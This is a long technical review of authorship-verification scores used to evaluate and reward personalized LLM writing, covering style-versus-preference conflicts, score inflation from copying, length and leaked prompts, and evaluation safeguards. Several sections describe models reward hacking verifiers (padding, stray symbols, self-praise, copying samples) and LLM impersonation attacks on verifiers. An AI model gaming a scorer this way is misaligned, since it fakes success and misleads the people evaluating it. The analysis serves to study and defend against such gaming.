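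Suppose a woman sends her assistant curt messages without punctuation, such as "boiler pressure dropped again do i just top it up". She types this way because it's quick. When she has had a choice of answers, she has nearly always picked the full, careful one. The assistant now drafts two replies:

- The short reply is "yeah top it up to 1.5 then leave it".
- The full reply explains how to top up the system while the boiler is cold. It adds that repeated drops often mean a leak or a faulty expansion vessel, and says when to call an engineer.

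These are invented scores for the two drafts:

| | LUAR similarity to her messages | Reward from a model of her choices |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 0.70 | −0.5 |
| Full reply | 0.45 | 1.5 |

The verifier ranks the short reply first. The reward model scores the full reply 2 higher, which implies an 88% chance that she would choose it. A more accurate verifier would still rank the short reply first, because it is more like her writing. Some developers already use a style-similarity score as a training reward, as in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025). An assistant trained that way on her messages would learn to write replies she doesn't want.

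Verifiers that are better at ignoring topic are worse at detecting preferences about content. LambdaG, for example, masks most content words, so it would give "Add the peanuts" and "Add the almonds" the same score even if the user is allergic to peanuts.

It is less clear how often people want replies unlike their own writing. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human-like the tone of responses was in several large human preference datasets. The preferred responses were about 4% less human-like than the rejected ones, and they were less human-like within every topic. A score that penalises machine-like text could therefore favour responses that people like slightly less, though the effect is small and is not evidence about any one user's style.

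*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) tested mimicry directly in a preregistered experiment with 162 people, who each chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For about half of them, the chatbot kept a friendly, moderately formal style. For the others, a program analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before every reply and told the chatbot how to adjust its style. People found the chatbot with the fixed style more satisfying and more personal. They even rated it as more adaptive, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74.

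This is weaker evidence against mimicry than it seems, because the two chatbots matched their users' function words about equally well on average. The adaptive one only kept the match from declining during the conversation. Brandt and Wang suspect that it seemed incoherent because its style changed from one reply to the next. The experiment is therefore evidence against unstable adaptation more than against similarity itself, and it can't show how people would react to a chatbot that consistently wrote as they do.

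Spohn and colleagues' APM benchmark separates the user's style from the user's preferences by design. It describes each simulated user by a list a of writing traits, such as enthusiastic or dry, and computes the preferences p from a table C of random numbers:

p = C a

Enthusiastic writers might want persuasive replies in one run and unpersuasive ones in the next. A judge rates how strongly a reply shows each quality. The reply's score is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the user's preference for that quality. Since every entry of C is equally likely to be positive or negative, a model that ignores the user scores zero on average. Spohn and colleagues prove this for any judge, however biased.

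The same proof applies to a model that copies the user's style. Its replies depend on a but not on C, so its gains and losses across runs cancel out on average. A perfect mimic would get high authorship scores but average zero for satisfying preferences. To do better, a system has to learn from feedback what people who write in a certain way want. The best method in the study trained a classifier to predict this from the user's messages, and it improved the reply for up to 1.79 users for each user whose reply it made worse.

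The random table is artificial, however. Real people who write formally may well tend to like formal replies, in which case mimicking their style would help on average. APM shows that a test can separate style from preference, but not how much real users' writing styles differ from the styles they prefer.

### When the user's own writing is the preference

Defenders of authorship scores can reply that the boiler example is about the wrong task. In ghostwriting, the user sends the model's text under her own name and wants it to sound like her, so matching her style is all or much of what she prefers. If she asks for a text to her sister, a curt message without punctuation may be exactly right.

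*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. A model drafts an email or summary, compares it with what the user wrote for the same task, and revises a written description of the user's preferences until the draft matches or the description stops changing. It then drops any preference that the user's earlier texts don't support. Adding this description to examples of the user's writing improved results by up to 9% over examples alone.

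The experiment can't show that real people's writing reveals what they want, because GPT-4o played the users. It wrote each sample by following a fixed list of preferences, such as using emojis or writing like an old radio announcer, so the samples matched the preferences by construction. Even so, the number of edits needed to turn the generated text into the user's text correlated only weakly (−0.11) with how well the model had inferred the preferences. Scores from an LLM judge that checked for each preference separately correlated much more strongly (0.73). Edit distance is a cruder measure than an authorship score, but the result suggests that closeness to a user's text may be a poor measure of how well a system understands the user.

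The reply also doesn't hold for several kinds of ghostwriting. People often want help because they are unhappy with their own writing. Someone applying for a job in a second language probably wants her errors corrected, even if this lowers the authorship score.

Users may also ask for a different style. Song and colleagues tested this with instructions to be warm, critical, concise or elaborative, and compared the output with what the user had written. Warm and critical instructions tended to lower the overlap scores of existing personalization methods. Song and colleagues call this "personalization collapse", but when a user asks for a warm, humorous message, a text she wrote without that instruction is no longer the right reference for what she wants.

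An email can match the author's style and still say the wrong thing. If the author wanted to decline an invitation and the draft accepts it, the draft is unacceptable even if it has her usual greeting and sentence length. An authorship score is useful here only for comparing drafts that already say what she means.

Authors can judge better than a verifier whether a draft sounds right to them, and Baumler and colleagues found only a weak correlation between authors' perceptions and LUAR scores. The case for authorship scores is therefore strongest when the user wants text that passes as her own writing, has suitable samples and has already decided what to say. The case does not hold for replies addressed to the user, unless she likes being answered in her own style.

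### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have scored the same personalized texts with both an authorship verifier and a reward model trained on users' choices. Sawant compared LUAR with an LLM judge, but the judge had no data on what the bloggers liked. *HyPerAlign* (2025) covers authorship and alignment with users' values, but as separate tasks with different outputs.

The closest comparison is probably in *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026). Zhang and He generated up to 30 candidates for each prompt and compared reward models' scores with each candidate's word overlap with the user's real text. For titles of academic papers, the correlation across candidates was negative for 46% of prompts with a reward model shared by all users, and for 37% with a separate model for each user. But the reward models were trained to predict word overlap, so the negative correlations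 are prediction errors, not evidence of a conflict between resembling the user's text and pleasing the user. Still, they show that the average correlation can be positive even when two scores disagree on many prompts, so a future study should report correlations for each prompt.

Such a study would also have to control for whether a person or a language model wrote the text, because reward models can be biased towards either. In *Frankentext* (2025), a general reward model called Skywork scored human-written stories well below stories by language models. Another reward model, WQRM, gave its highest average score to random fragments of human writing joined without connecting text. LUAR also tends to score human writing higher, so its scores might match WQRM's and differ from Skywork's for reasons unrelated to the user.

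A good design would recruit people who provide both writing samples and choices. For each prompt, one language model would write four drafts:

| | Meets the user's content preferences | Violates them |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's style | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
| In another participant's style | Draft 3 | Draft 4 |

Using one model to write all four drafts would keep traces of machine writing roughly constant, and taking the other style from a participant would prevent a draft from counting as a match just because it is informal. The researchers would score every draft with several verifiers and with a reward model trained only on the user's earlier choices. The user would then choose between pairs of drafts without knowing how they differ. Half of the prompts should ask for something the user will send, and half should ask for an answer to the user's question.

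A valid verifier's scores should differ between the rows of the table but not between the columns. The users' choices would show how much they care about the difference between rows. They should care a lot for ghostwriting and perhaps very little for answers. With 100 users making 20 choices each, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if the choices were independent, and somewhat more in practice. Repeating some of the choices a few weeks later would show how consistent the users are, which limits how well any score could predict their choices.

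An easier first step would be to run LUAR on Ma and colleagues' pairs, using the askers' earlier posts as reference texts. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair without trying to imitate anyone, so a pure measure of style should do little better than chance. If LUAR did much better, its scores would probably reflect the subjects the asker cares about.

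## What raises a score without a closer match in style

A study like this would also have to check that high scores came from imitating the author's style. A system can raise its authorship score without learning how the author writes, for example by repeating the author's own sentences.

### Copying the samples

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, found a clear case of copying while testing a new way to rewrite text in another person's style. Their method changes a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it writes. They had the model rewrite a sample of the target author's writing with one aspect of its style reversed, such as making funny text serious. The average difference between the activations for the sample and for these rewrites gives a direction, s. Adding a multiple of s to the activations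 h pushes new text towards the author's style:

h′ = h + αs

They combined the directions for tone, perspective, structure and figurative language, and searched for a suitable strength α for each text.

In the Reddit test, each method rewrote 16 posts by each of 15 source authors in the style of each of 15 target authors, making 3,600 rewrites. The sample for each target author was several of that author's posts joined together. Tran and colleagues used two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B, and compared their method with several others, including plain prompting, which just asks the model to imitate the sample. These are some of the results:

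| | LUAR | Overlap with sample (ROUGE-L) | Meaning kept (SBERT) | Length relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting, Llama | 0.849 | 0.591 | 0.293 | 23.5 |
| Plain prompting, Qwen | 0.770 | 0.411 | 0.607 | 14.3 |
| Prompting with a style description, Qwen | 0.653 | 0.074 | 0.796 | 25.6 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.068 | 0.735 | 4.4 |
| Activation steering, Llama | 0.656 | 0.039 | 0.681 | 0.9 |
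| Activation steering, Qwen | 0.665 | 0.044 | 0.821 | 1.3 |

The LUAR column shows (1 + cosine similarity) / 2, so 0.849 is a cosine similarity of 0.70 and 0.656 is one of 0.31.

Plain prompting with Llama has by far the highest LUAR score, but its outputs share much of their wording with the sample, keep little of the source post's meaning and are 23 times as long as the post. The model apparently often returned much of the sample instead of rewriting the post. A high score is correct for copied text, because the target author wrote it. But the score is no evidence that the model can write anything new in that style, and Tran and colleagues leave plain prompting out when they rank the methods.

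A check on meaning catches wholesale copying. In *TinyStyler*, returning the target author's text unchanged gets a perfect 1.00 for movement towards the target and 0.00 for meaning. Partial copying is harder to catch, since the output can cover what the user asked for and still reuse whole sentences from the samples.

Gemini 3 Pro copied reviewers' sentences, some with small changes, in the product reviews that Gupta and Ishihara tested. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". With the simple prompt, it copied 743 sentences exactly, nearly four per review. The detailed prompt prohibited copying, but Gemini still copied 690 sentences exactly. The same prompt reduced exact copies from 38 to 2 for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 13 to 1 for GPT 5.2 Pro.

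People also repeat themselves, so some overlap is appropriate. Gupta and Ishihara compared two sets of three real reviews by each of the 100 reviewers and found 58 identical sentences in total. They also measured how many three-word sequences the most similar sentences shared. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.33 for the real reviews, more than 0.90 for Gemini and below 0.30 for every other model. The other models may therefore have reused too few of the reviewers' favourite phrases.

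Overlap scores also depend on length. In its usual form, ROUGE-L combines the share of the output that matches the sample with the share of the sample that the output covers. If the sample is 16 posts long, a one-post rewrite copied word for word from it would score only 2 / 17, or about 0.12. Activation steering's 0.039 is therefore weaker evidence against copying than it seems next to 0.591, although common words alone could produce a score that low. The length of the longest copied passage is easier to interpret. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) reports a measure of this kind alongside BLEU against the author's training texts. A high BLEU score there suggests copying, whereas overlap with the user's real text counts as success in personalization benchmarks.

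LUAR scores can also rise as the text becomes less usable. When Tran and colleagues increased the steering strength from 0.3 to 0.9 on their development data, LUAR cosine similarity rose from 0.16 to 0.38, while the meaning score fell from 0.91 to 0.30. The Wegmann model's score peaked at a strength of 0.5 and then declined. Even at the strengths they chose, the method sometimes exaggerated the target author's habits. For an author who occasionally wrote in capitals, it turned "practically untouchable" into "PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!".

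### Scoring against texts the system has seen

Copying was especially effective at raising scores in these two studies because both compared the output with the same texts the model had received. Gupta and Ishihara had three other reviews by each person and could have compared the output with those instead.

In *SeenRef*, Jung and An (2026) measured how much the choice of reference texts affects the score. For each of 160 contributors to English Wikipedia's discussion pages, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a language model, on eight of the person's comments. They then used the adapter to reconstruct another comment by that person from a list of that comment's points. They scored the result against the eight training comments and against eight comments not used in training.

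Changing the reference texts can change the score of any text, including the author's real comment. Jung and An therefore subtract the real comment's score each time:

inflation = [seen(output) − seen(real)] − [unseen(output) − unseen(real)]

Here "seen" is the similarity to the training comments and "unseen" is the similarity to the others. On LUAR, the outputs scored 0.022 higher than the author's real comments when the references were training comments. They scored 0.004 higher when the references were unseen, which could be chance. The inflation is the difference, about 0.019.

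The choice of references has a small effect on the score in absolute terms, but a large one compared with the effect of personalization. The right author's adapter scored 0.054 higher than an adapter trained on someone else when the references were the training comments, but only 0.032 higher when they were unseen comments. About 40% of its apparent advantage therefore came from the choice of references.

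Other methods had the same problem in a similar experiment by Jung and An with 294 Korean authors. LambdaG scored the outputs higher than the authors' real comments when it used the training texts as references, and lower when it used unseen texts. Claude models acting as judges preferred the right author's adapter to another author's in 75% of cases when given training texts, and in 63% when given unseen texts.

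Memorisation does not fully explain the inflated scores. When given the points of a comment it was trained on, the standard Korean adapter reproduced at least 100 consecutive characters of that comment 95.5% of the time. An adapter with less training did so only 1.7% of the time, yet its scores were inflated by the same amount. Only one of the test outputs shared 40 or more consecutive characters with its reference, so checking for overlap would not have revealed the inflation.

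Jung and An found no clear inflation in LUAR scores for models that had the reference texts only in their prompts, though a model that copied as much as Gemini 3 Pro might show some. They also couldn't detect it in adapters trained on 32 texts per author. Scoring against texts the model hasn't seen is still an easy precaution, but it doesn't replace checking the output for copied text, because copied sentences are the author's own writing and will resemble the author's other texts too.

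### Longer outputs

On average, TinyStyler's outputs were 4.4 times as long as the source on Reddit and 2.3 times as long on tweets. Tran and colleagues point out that a longer text gives an embedding more style to match.

Sawant's results suggest how large this effect can be. Pooling five posts instead of comparing single ones raised the four methods' average LUAR similarities by about 0.14, although the style of the posts hadn't changed. The floor rose even more, by 0.23, so extra text also raises the LUAR similarity between different people's writing. Pooling separate posts isn't quite the same as writing one long post, but a developer who compared a long output with a floor for short texts could similarly mistake the effect of length for a closer match in style.

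Length also affects accuracy. In *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual test of how well models find texts by the same author, one embedding model had a match in its top five results for 16% of the shortest documents and 50% of the longest. A long output's score can therefore be higher and more reliable than a short one's.

Longer texts do not always score higher, however. Prompting with a style description made the Reddit posts 25.6 times as long, but its LUAR score was below that of activation steering, which hardly changed their length. It is therefore unclear how much TinyStyler gained from length. Length probably lowered its score on long texts, since its developers had trained it only on comments of up to 60 tokens and it cut these texts to about a third of their original length.

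Evaluators can remove most of this uncertainty by comparing texts of equal length. Gupta and Ishihara cut every generated review to about 700 words, the length of the real reviews, ending each at a complete sentence.

### Training and scoring with the same embedding

TinyStyler takes the target author's style as an embedding from the Wegmann model, and its developers also used that model to select training examples. They therefore reserved LUAR for the evaluation.

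Later comparisons support this precaution. On Reddit, Tran and colleagues' method with Qwen scored higher than TinyStyler on LUAR (0.665 to 0.648) but much lower on the Wegmann model (0.678 to 0.788). Jung and An's adapters also scored higher than TinyStyler on LUAR and lower on the Wegmann model. At least part of TinyStyler's score on the Wegmann model reflects a fit to the particular texts it received, because Jung and An found that the score was inflated by 0.025 when those texts were also the references. They found no such inflation on LUAR. TinyStyler may also be better at the features that the Wegmann model measures.

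Scoring with a different embedding doesn't guarantee an independent check. TinyStyler, the Wegmann model and LUAR were all trained on Reddit comments, so they may fail in the same ways. A different kind of verifier, such as LambdaG, would be a stronger check.

Because length and the shared embedding made the automatic scores hard to interpret, Tran and colleagues also had people compare TinyStyler with the Qwen version of their activation steering method. Three annotators judged each of 70 Reddit items without knowing which system had written which rewrite. They chose activation steering 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, they chose activation steering 61.6% of the time (95% interval 53–70%). GPT-4.1 compared the two systems' styles on all the items and, also excluding ties, chose activation steering in 71% of cases on Reddit, 81% on tweets and 94% on long texts.

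These preferences agree with LUAR and contradict the Wegmann model, as expected if the shared embedding had raised TinyStyler's score. But TinyStyler also scored slightly higher on Reddit with StyleDistance, which it doesn't use, so the shared embedding may not be the only reason for the disagreement. The human test also used only some of the shortest items, to save the annotators reading time. On long texts, the judge may have preferred activation steering partly because TinyStyler's versions were so much shorter.

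### Prompts that reveal the author's style

A prompt can contain the author's style even when the evaluator gives the model no writing samples. When Sawant's prompts quoted the opening sentence of each real post, his LLM judge accepted 50% of the unpersonalized posts as the blogger's, compared with 22% when the prompts contained neutral summaries instead.

With leaked prompts, a model with no samples did better than the real authors, since the judge accepted only 30% of the bloggers' own posts. The model's posts also matched 58.7% of the bloggers' traits, compared with 42.7% for their real posts. In the workshop paper, Sawant warns that such leaks can hide or reverse differences between methods. He reports this test only for the LLM judge, so the effect on LUAR scores is unknown.

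Summaries can leak too, mainly through shared words. Jung and An had Claude Sonnet 5.5 list the points of each Korean comment in neutral phrases, and the lists still contained 30.6% of the comment's words. They then scored the lists as if they were finished imitations, using chrF, which counts shared character sequences. The lists scored 27.91 and the outputs of adapters trained on the author's comments scored 27.87, so on this measure the training added nothing to what the prompt already provided.

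The right author's adapter scored 1.52 points below the untrained model at first, but 2.43 points above it when Jung and An removed the words in the list from both texts before scoring. Any developer who builds prompts from a user's real texts could score the prompt itself with almost no work.

### Reading a table of results

A single column of authorship scores can't show whether any of this has happened. These checks help:

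| Check | Possible source of inflation | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the samples | Copying | The output shares more phrases with the samples than the author's own texts share with each other |
| Length ratio | More text to match | Outputs are much longer than the source or the reference texts |
| Meaning kept | Copying or garbled text | The style score rises while the meaning score falls |
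| Wrong-author comparison | Sounding more human or more casual in general | Similarity to other authors rises as much as similarity to the target |
| Unpersonalized baseline | Leaked prompts or shared topics | The score is almost as high without any samples |
| Unseen references and a separate scorer | Training on the references or with the scoring embedding | The system's lead shrinks when either one changes |

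The wrong-author comparison and the unpersonalized baseline are most useful together. Let P be the personalized output, U the unpersonalized output, and s the similarity to the target author or to other authors. Then

personal gain = [s(P, target) − s(P, others)] − [s(U, target) − s(U, others)]

The first bracket removes whatever makes the output more like everyone's writing. The second bracket removes any resemblance to the target that comes from the prompt, such as a shared topic.

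Suppose a personalized email scores 0.55 against the user's writing and 0.48 against other people's, while an unpersonalized one scores 0.50 and 0.46. Personalization raises the score against the user's writing by 0.05, but it also raises the score against other people's writing by 0.02, so only 0.03 of the gain is specific to the user. This calculation doesn't correct for copying, because sentences taken from the user's samples also resemble her writing more than other people's.

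Tran and colleagues report overlap, length and meaning, which is enough to rule out plain prompting as the best method. They also report an unsteered baseline for the development data, where steering raised the cosine similarity on LUAR from 0.14 to 0.30. They do not report a wrong-author comparison. One of their steered rewrites ends "lol no u r soooo wrong lol", which would probably move a post closer to many Reddit users at once. They could make the comparison without generating new text, since every source post already has a version for each of the 15 target authors.

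## What happens when a score is optimised or attacked

Most of the systems discussed so far wrote their texts without any feedback from the authorship score. A developer can also use the score as a reward and train a model to produce whatever text raises it. A verifier that is accurate on ordinary text can become unreliable when used as a reward, because training favours the texts it scores too highly.

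Selection alone can raise the score by more than the style improves. Suppose a model writes 50 drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each draft's score is its true closeness to the author's style plus an error, and both have a standard deviation of 0.05 across the drafts. If they are independent and normally distributed, the chosen draft will score about 0.16 above the average draft, but only about 0.08 of that will come from being closer to the author's style. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.10 instead, the gain in score rises to about 0.25, while the gain in style falls to about 0.05.

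Training can go further than selection because it changes what the model writes. The drafts may become unlike any kind of text the verifier has been tested on, and its known accuracy would then be weak evidence of how well it judges them.

Reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task, is well documented in other kinds of writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that a model trained on a learned judge's scores wrote responses about 50% longer than those of a model trained on examples, with more than three times as much unnecessary justification or praise of its own work. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models trained directly on a self-verification signal put stray symbols into their stories. In one story, a jumble of punctuation marks appears where the text should say how long a reporter has covered small-town oddities.

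### LUAR as a reward

Liu and colleagues used LUAR as a reward in 2024. Their system, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, rewrites a Reddit post in the style of another user after seeing five of that user's posts. In the first stage of training, GPT-3.5 paraphrased posts by 10,000 users in neutral wording, and the model learned to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. In the second stage, it learned to raise this reward:

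R = T + A − (LP^α − 1)

T is the LUAR similarity between the output and the target author's posts, and A is 1 minus its similarity to the source author's posts. The last term penalises changes in length:

LP = exp(1 − shorter length / longer length)

With α at 0.5, an output as long as the source loses nothing, one that is half or twice as long loses 0.28, and an empty one loses 0.65.

Liu and colleagues added the penalty because preliminary runs with only T and A sometimes produced models that wrote empty or very short texts. This may be because a text can get a high T + A by resembling neither author. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.6 to the source author and 0.5 to the target gets 0.9, while a text too short to resemble either, with a similarity of 0.2 to both, gets 1.0.

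The reward has no term for meaning, which Liu and colleagues left out for efficiency and stability. They credit a KL penalty with preserving most of the meaning. This penalty grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those it had before the second stage.

They tried three training algorithms. PPO scores texts the model writes during training, while DPO and CPO learn from pairs of texts the reward has already ranked. The last row of the table shows an earlier prompting method by Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch.

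| | Toward target | Away from source | Closer to target than source | Meaning kept (SBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.137 | 0.707 | 32% | 0.754 |
| PPO | 0.147 | 0.773 | 48% | 0.729 |
| DPO | 0.164 | 0.748 | 44% | 0.733 |
| CPO | 0.165 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.726 |
| Prompting | 0.159 | 0.845 | 59% | 0.529 |

Reward training raised all three style scores and slightly lowered the meaning score. The gains were small, although the model was trained on the same embedding that scored it. Even with CPO, the rewrites covered only 16.5% of the distance to the target author. The prompting method did better on two of the style scores, partly because it sometimes copied irrelevant content from the target author's posts.

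Liu and colleagues used PPO to reward a model only for moving away from the source author's style, not for moving toward the target author's. The away score rose to 0.761, but the toward score fell to 0.111, below its value before reward training.

### What people saw

Liu and colleagues collected human judgments only for a second task, in which the model rewrote English essays to read as if the writer had a different native language. They based the reward on a classifier trained to recognise 11 native languages, because LUAR recognised them poorly. They used the same classifier to measure the results.

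After reward training with CPO, the classifier assigned 66% of essays to the target language and not to the source language, up from 30%. The SBERT meaning score fell only from 0.917 to 0.897.

The human judges saw three examples of each style and decided which style a rewritten text had. They chose the target style 52% of the time before reward training and 54% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated how much of the original meaning the text kept, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average fell from 1.27 to 1.02, a larger loss of meaning than SBERT had measured.

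We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to satisfy the classifier. But choosing between two options at random would give 50%, so the judges may have been unable to recognise either style. Liu and colleagues also give an example of real imitation. The target sample was all in lower case, with many misspellings, spaces before the commas and "alot" as one word. The reward-trained model reproduced all of these habits, and no other system reproduced any of them.

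### Training a story writer on a verifier's scores

In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) optimised much harder against a verifier's score. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories in the style of Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Thomas Hardy or Mark Twain, with a separate copy for each.

They first built the verifier, which they call a judge, by fine-tuning GTE-large, an embedding model for matching texts by meaning. The training data was 100,000 pairs of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Both passages in a pair came from books on the same subject, such as adventure stories, so that subject matter would reveal less about whether they shared an author. They labelled pairs of original passages 1 if the same author wrote both and 0 if not.

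The labels in between came from passages in which another language model had rewritten a share r of the sentences:

x = ((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))²

The label is x rounded to the nearest tenth. For example, a same-author pair got 0.7 if a model had rewritten 30% of each passage. Liu, Bahja and colleagues wanted a reward that rises gradually as an imitation improves. But nobody checked whether pairs labelled 0.7 were closer in style than pairs labelled 0.6. The middle of the scale, which matters most while a model is still learning, depends on the assumption that rewriting more sentences removes more of the style.

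Fine-tuning made the judge much better at telling authors apart, including authors who were not in its training data. The average gap in similarity between same-author and different-author pairs grew from 0.06 to 0.41.

The story writer then learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of stories, 16 in this case, and each story i gets a reward rᵢ. In the variant used here, the story's advantage is the difference from the group's average:

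Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r₁₆) / 16

Training makes the words of stories with a positive advantage more probable and those of stories with a negative advantage less probable. A story with a reward of 0.75 in a group that averages 0.60 has an advantage of 0.15. The model learns equally whether the 0.15 comes from better style or from an error by the judge.

The reward had three parts:

r = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

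The style score was the judge's similarity score for the story and a passage from one book by the target author, such as *Pride and Prejudice*. A language model graded the content, mainly for basic writing quality and for following the requested plot. It gave a low grade to any story that contained the author's name or the book's title, which blocked one shortcut. The completeness score depended on the story's length and whether it included a required closing line.

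### Problems during training

Liu, Bahja and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty on the Twain model. A stronger penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point, but at the two strongest settings the model's word probabilities moved away from it rapidly. The reward also improved little, and training often deteriorated partway through. They therefore chose a very weak penalty, which gave smoother training and higher rewards. With a penalty this weak, little besides the reward kept the model from drifting into odd ways of writing.

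They also used only 50 plots, 40 for training and 10 for testing. They acknowledge that this can encourage the model to repeat structures that earn high rewards, such as similar openings, but they don't report how often it did. Scoring the style of one story at a time can't detect this repetition. If every story opened the same way, each could still resemble Austen, but a reader of several would notice.

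### A score of 0.893 from the same judge

On the test plots, the trained models scored far higher than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model 15 times their size and the best of the four models used for comparison:

| Style score | Trained 8B model | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 |
| Mark Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 |
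| Average | 0.893 | 0.516 |

Liu, Bahja and colleagues attribute the lower scores for Hardy and Dickens to features the model failed to learn, such as Hardy's dialect words and the French phrases in *A Tale of Two Cities*.

The score of 0.893 is not a probability or a percentage of Austen's style. It is the judge's similarity s on a new scale:

style score = (s − a) / (b − a), limited to the range from 0 to 1

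Here a is the 25th percentile for different-author pairs and b is the 75th percentile for same-author pairs. For 1,500-word passages, about the length of the stories, the paper gives a = 0.226, b = 0.816 and an average similarity of 0.663 for same-author pairs. If the table was computed with these values, an average pair of genuine passages by one author would score (0.663 − 0.226) / 0.590 = 0.74. The generated stories would then resemble the author more than the author's own passages usually resemble each other.

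This could mean that the models had learned to exploit the judge, as when Sawant's imitations matched more of a blogger's traits than the blogger's own posts did. But it could also be because each model learned to imitate a single book and was tested against passages from that book, whereas the same-author pairs in the judge's training data came from different books. Two passages from *Pride and Prejudice* might well score above 0.74, so the right ceiling would come from scoring pairs of passages from the same book.

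The bigger problem is that the same judge filtered the stories for the first stage of training, supplied the reward and scored the test. Any feature the judge mistakes for Austen's style would have raised the result at all three stages. GPT-OSS-120B wasn't trained against this judge, so the published figures can't show how much of the gap between 0.893 and 0.516 comes from what the smaller models learned about style and how much from what they learned about the judge.

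Liu, Bahja and colleagues excluded *Pride and Prejudice* and *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* from the judge's training data, so the judge could not have memorised them. The story-writing models could still have learned to exploit the judge's errors. The results also contain no human judgments, no content scores for the finished models and no scores for the model before GRPO, so it is unclear how much GRPO added.

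Two checks would need no new training: scoring the stories with a different verifier, such as LambdaG, and comparing each model's stories with all four books. If the Austen model's stories also scored 0.9 against Dickens, the model would have learned to write text that scores highly against nineteenth-century novels in general.

### People imitating other people

Researchers tested authorship methods against deliberate imitation long before language models existed. In adversarial stylometry, they ask writers to disguise their style (obfuscation) or adopt someone else's (imitation), then test whether the methods still work.

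The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes an influential 2009 experiment by Brennan and Greenstadt. Participants, who were not trained writers, read only 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, then described their own day in the third person in a similar style. Methods that had identified people's ordinary writing with high accuracy did worse than chance on these imitations. Two of the methods attributed the imitations to McCarthy half the time.

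McCarthy's bleak, sparse prose is unusually easy to recognise, so the result may not apply to an ordinary person's emails. The experiment also tested attribution rather than verification. An imitation could be closer to McCarthy than to any other candidate and still be too unlike his work to pass verification. But the experiment showed that accuracy on sincere writing doesn't carry over to writing meant to mislead.

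A closer analysis can sometimes expose an imitation that a simple count would miss. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists found that his semicolons served a different grammatical function from hers.

### Imitation by prompting

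The verifiers in Zeng and Nini's experiment mostly rejected GPT-4o's imitations of emails, text messages and tweets. The evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. STAR, an embedding model similar to LUAR, gave the strongest evidence in all three genres. AdHominem's likelihood ratios were close to neutral, so it hardly distinguished between the target author and someone else.

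All the imitations in a genre were rewrites of a single source text. This kept the content constant but made the results depend on only three source texts.

More strategic attacks have been more successful. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) used open language models to attack verification systems. Gupta and Ishihara report that, across a range of conditions, these attacks reached maximum success rates of 78% for impersonation and 92% for obfuscation. These maximums don't describe a typical attack, but they show that verifiers that resist simple prompts can still be vulnerable.

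### Why resistance to prompting is not enough

Zeng and Nini say they tested an entry-level attacker and did not examine fine-tuning or feedback from a verifier. Both are normal parts of training a personalized model. A developer who uses a verifier as a reward may not intend to deceive anyone, but training still searches for texts that the verifier accepts.

A prompted model gets no information about the verifier. Even when GPT-4o voted on its own drafts, the votes reflected only its estimate of the author's style. During GRPO training, by contrast, the verifier scores every draft, so one pass through the 1,800 training prompts for a single novelist, with 16 stories per prompt, provides 28,800 scores.

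Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one imitation in 1,000. A test with 200 prompted imitations would probably reveal no failures. In a training run with 28,800 drafts, about 29 would be wrongly accepted. Each would receive an unusually high reward, so the model would learn to write more texts like them. The verifier's error rate on prompted imitations would then no longer apply to the model's texts.

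Optimising against a verifier doesn't always succeed. Liu and colleagues optimised for LUAR similarity, yet more than half of the rewritten sets remained closer to the source author than to the target. Their model was small and had to handle any author from a few examples, while each of the later story-writing models specialised in one book. A verifier's resistance to such training therefore also depends on the generator and the amount of training. Gupta and Ishihara propose tests in which the generator and the verifier both improve over successive rounds, which would give a more realistic estimate of the risk.

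### Checking the result with another verifier

The simplest safeguard is probably a held-out verifier, meaning one that was not used in training. In the earlier example with 50 drafts, the chosen draft scored 0.16 above average, and half of that margin came from the verifier's error. If a second verifier's errors are unrelated to the first's, it will score the same draft only about 0.08 above average, which is the true gain in style.

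If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, however, the second verifier will show a gain of about 0.12, and a third of that gain will still be error. LambdaG is therefore probably a better check on LUAR than a second embedding trained on Reddit, because that embedding's errors are more likely to correlate with LUAR's.

A second verifier also stops being independent if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose the best version of a model, because this optimises the model for that verifier too, though more slowly. The final test should use a verifier, and preferably also human readers, that had no influence on any of these choices.

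### Combining rewards

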